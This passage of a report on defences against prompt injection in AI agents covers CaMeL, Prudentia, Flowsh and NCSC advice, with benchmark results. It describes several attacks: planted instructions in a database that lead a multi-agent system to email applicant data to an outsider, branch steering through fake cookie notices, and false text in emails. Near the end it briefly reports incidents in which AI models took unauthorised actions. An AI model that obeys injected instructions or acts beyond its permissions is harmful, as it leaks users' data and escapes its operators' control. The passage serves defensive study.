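If Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read a budget, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Carla. The software would stop a reply to the supplier that drew on either document. It might also stop a legitimate reply, such as one that gives a delivery date from an internal email. The user would then have to approve the message.

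### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that the planning model wrote into its program from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call satisfies the security rules, but how much protection this provides depends on the rules.

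Neither guarantee ensures that the content is true. The attacker's email can still make the summary omit an urgent message or include a false bank account number, and the user may act on it. If the program includes a choice, such as accepting whichever meeting time the email proposes, false text can determine the outcome. Task tampering also remains possible unless a rule requires the disputed value to come from a trusted source. The guarantees also assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the request may not be if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

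Much of CaMeL's protection depends on its security rules. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks succeeded without the rules when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which followed CaMeL's design but defeated its purpose.

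### Tasks completed and added cost

Later studies that tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark agree that it stops nearly all the attacks and makes the agent much less useful.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against one defence, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). With the paper's own defence, it completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL using GPT-4.1, with CaMeL's rules enforced. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the agent completed 40.4% of tasks when there was no attack. With Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time and the agent completed 82.1% of tasks when there was no attack. A company choosing between CaMeL and Progent would have to decide whether blocking more attacks is worth completing about half as many tasks.

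Some of the loss may come from how researchers set up the tests. CaMeL writes the program that processes a tool's output before it sees any of that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. Stronger models also lose less. On multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran without security rules, which would probably have increased the loss.

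CaMeL also requires more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The extra tokens are affordable for an assistant that handles a few emails, but they become expensive when a company runs agents all day.

### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without security rules, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

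Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the third agent's planning model never receives the summary. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how much these defenses would help the newest models against stronger attacks.

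### Agents that operate a screen

Planning actions in advance is harder when an agent uses a mouse and keyboard, because where it should click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write a program with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo.

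The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of a strong agent's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark without protection. With protection, it solved 62 of these within five attempts but only 31 on the first. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who can't easily tell which attempt succeeded. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because an unprotected agent would also fail some of the 109 if it tried them again.

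The apparent 19% improvement in a smaller model, UI-TARS, also reflects extra attempts. It solved 60 tasks without protection. With protection, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. The protected version used 1.88 times as many tokens.

An attacker can still exploit what the second model sees, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the program has a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and adding a check by another model, but some attacks got past both. Rules about data are also difficult to apply here, because the same click could close a notice or confirm a purchase.

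### Whether strict designs remove too much flexibility

*Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that designs like CaMeL give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The low completion rates support this, and some tasks, such as working through a to-do list in an email, can't be planned in advance.

One reply is that many tasks need less flexibility than they seem to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. For example, telling colleagues about a holiday always involves finding their addresses and sending a message, even if the number of recipients varies.

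Kolluri and colleagues make a stronger reply, that researchers usually compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that can do anything, but in practice the unprotected agent would need approval for every consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks this way. FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model read untrusted text if it accepts restrictions on its later actions, completed 50.1%. The researchers' own system, Prudentia, which also tells the planning model what the rules are, completed 59.1%.

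Prudentia can ask the user to approve a source instead of individual actions. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and the agent can do all ten. This saves effort but gives the sender much of the user's authority, so the same approval would also cover a harmful eleventh job written in invisible text. The researchers also assume that people will stop any harmful action they are asked about. Anthropic's experiment makes that doubtful, although people might read a rare request more carefully.

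Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to the command line, where a command's effects are often impossible to predict. Their software, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the rules, and it checks network requests before sending them because data can't be taken back once sent. It asks the user only when a command would break a rule.

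On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 points fewer tasks. None of 19 attacks succeeded when the software blocked unsafe actions without asking anyone, even if the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. The drop in completed tasks was much smaller than in most tests of CaMeL, though the tasks were different and the results come from Flowsh's own developers.

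A product can also use a strict design for only some tasks. A company could let an agent browse freely for research but require a fixed plan for payments, where there is more to lose and the steps are more predictable.

### The NCSC's practical advice

The NCSC's advice follows from its view that prompt injection may never be completely solved. David C recommends that developers first make sure everyone responsible for a system understands that some risk will remain. Developers should then design the system as if an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and limit those tools with ordinary software rather than another language model.

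Marking outside text can make attacks harder, but he warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can always reword an instruction. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

The agency has since published advice on agents, telling organisations to give them the minimum access for the shortest time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised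 actions. It recommends sandboxes for higher-risk uses and warns against relying only on built-in safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners go further, advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

David C advises against using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable, which leaves each organisation to decide what it can tolerate. An assistant that summarises email can be acceptable if its user checks important messages before acting on them. An agent that pays invoices from the same inbox without supervision is much harder to justify, because a single false account number could cost more than the agent saves. If separate software pays only accounts that the company has already verified, the agent can still prepare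 the payments, but a planted email can no longer divert them to a new account.
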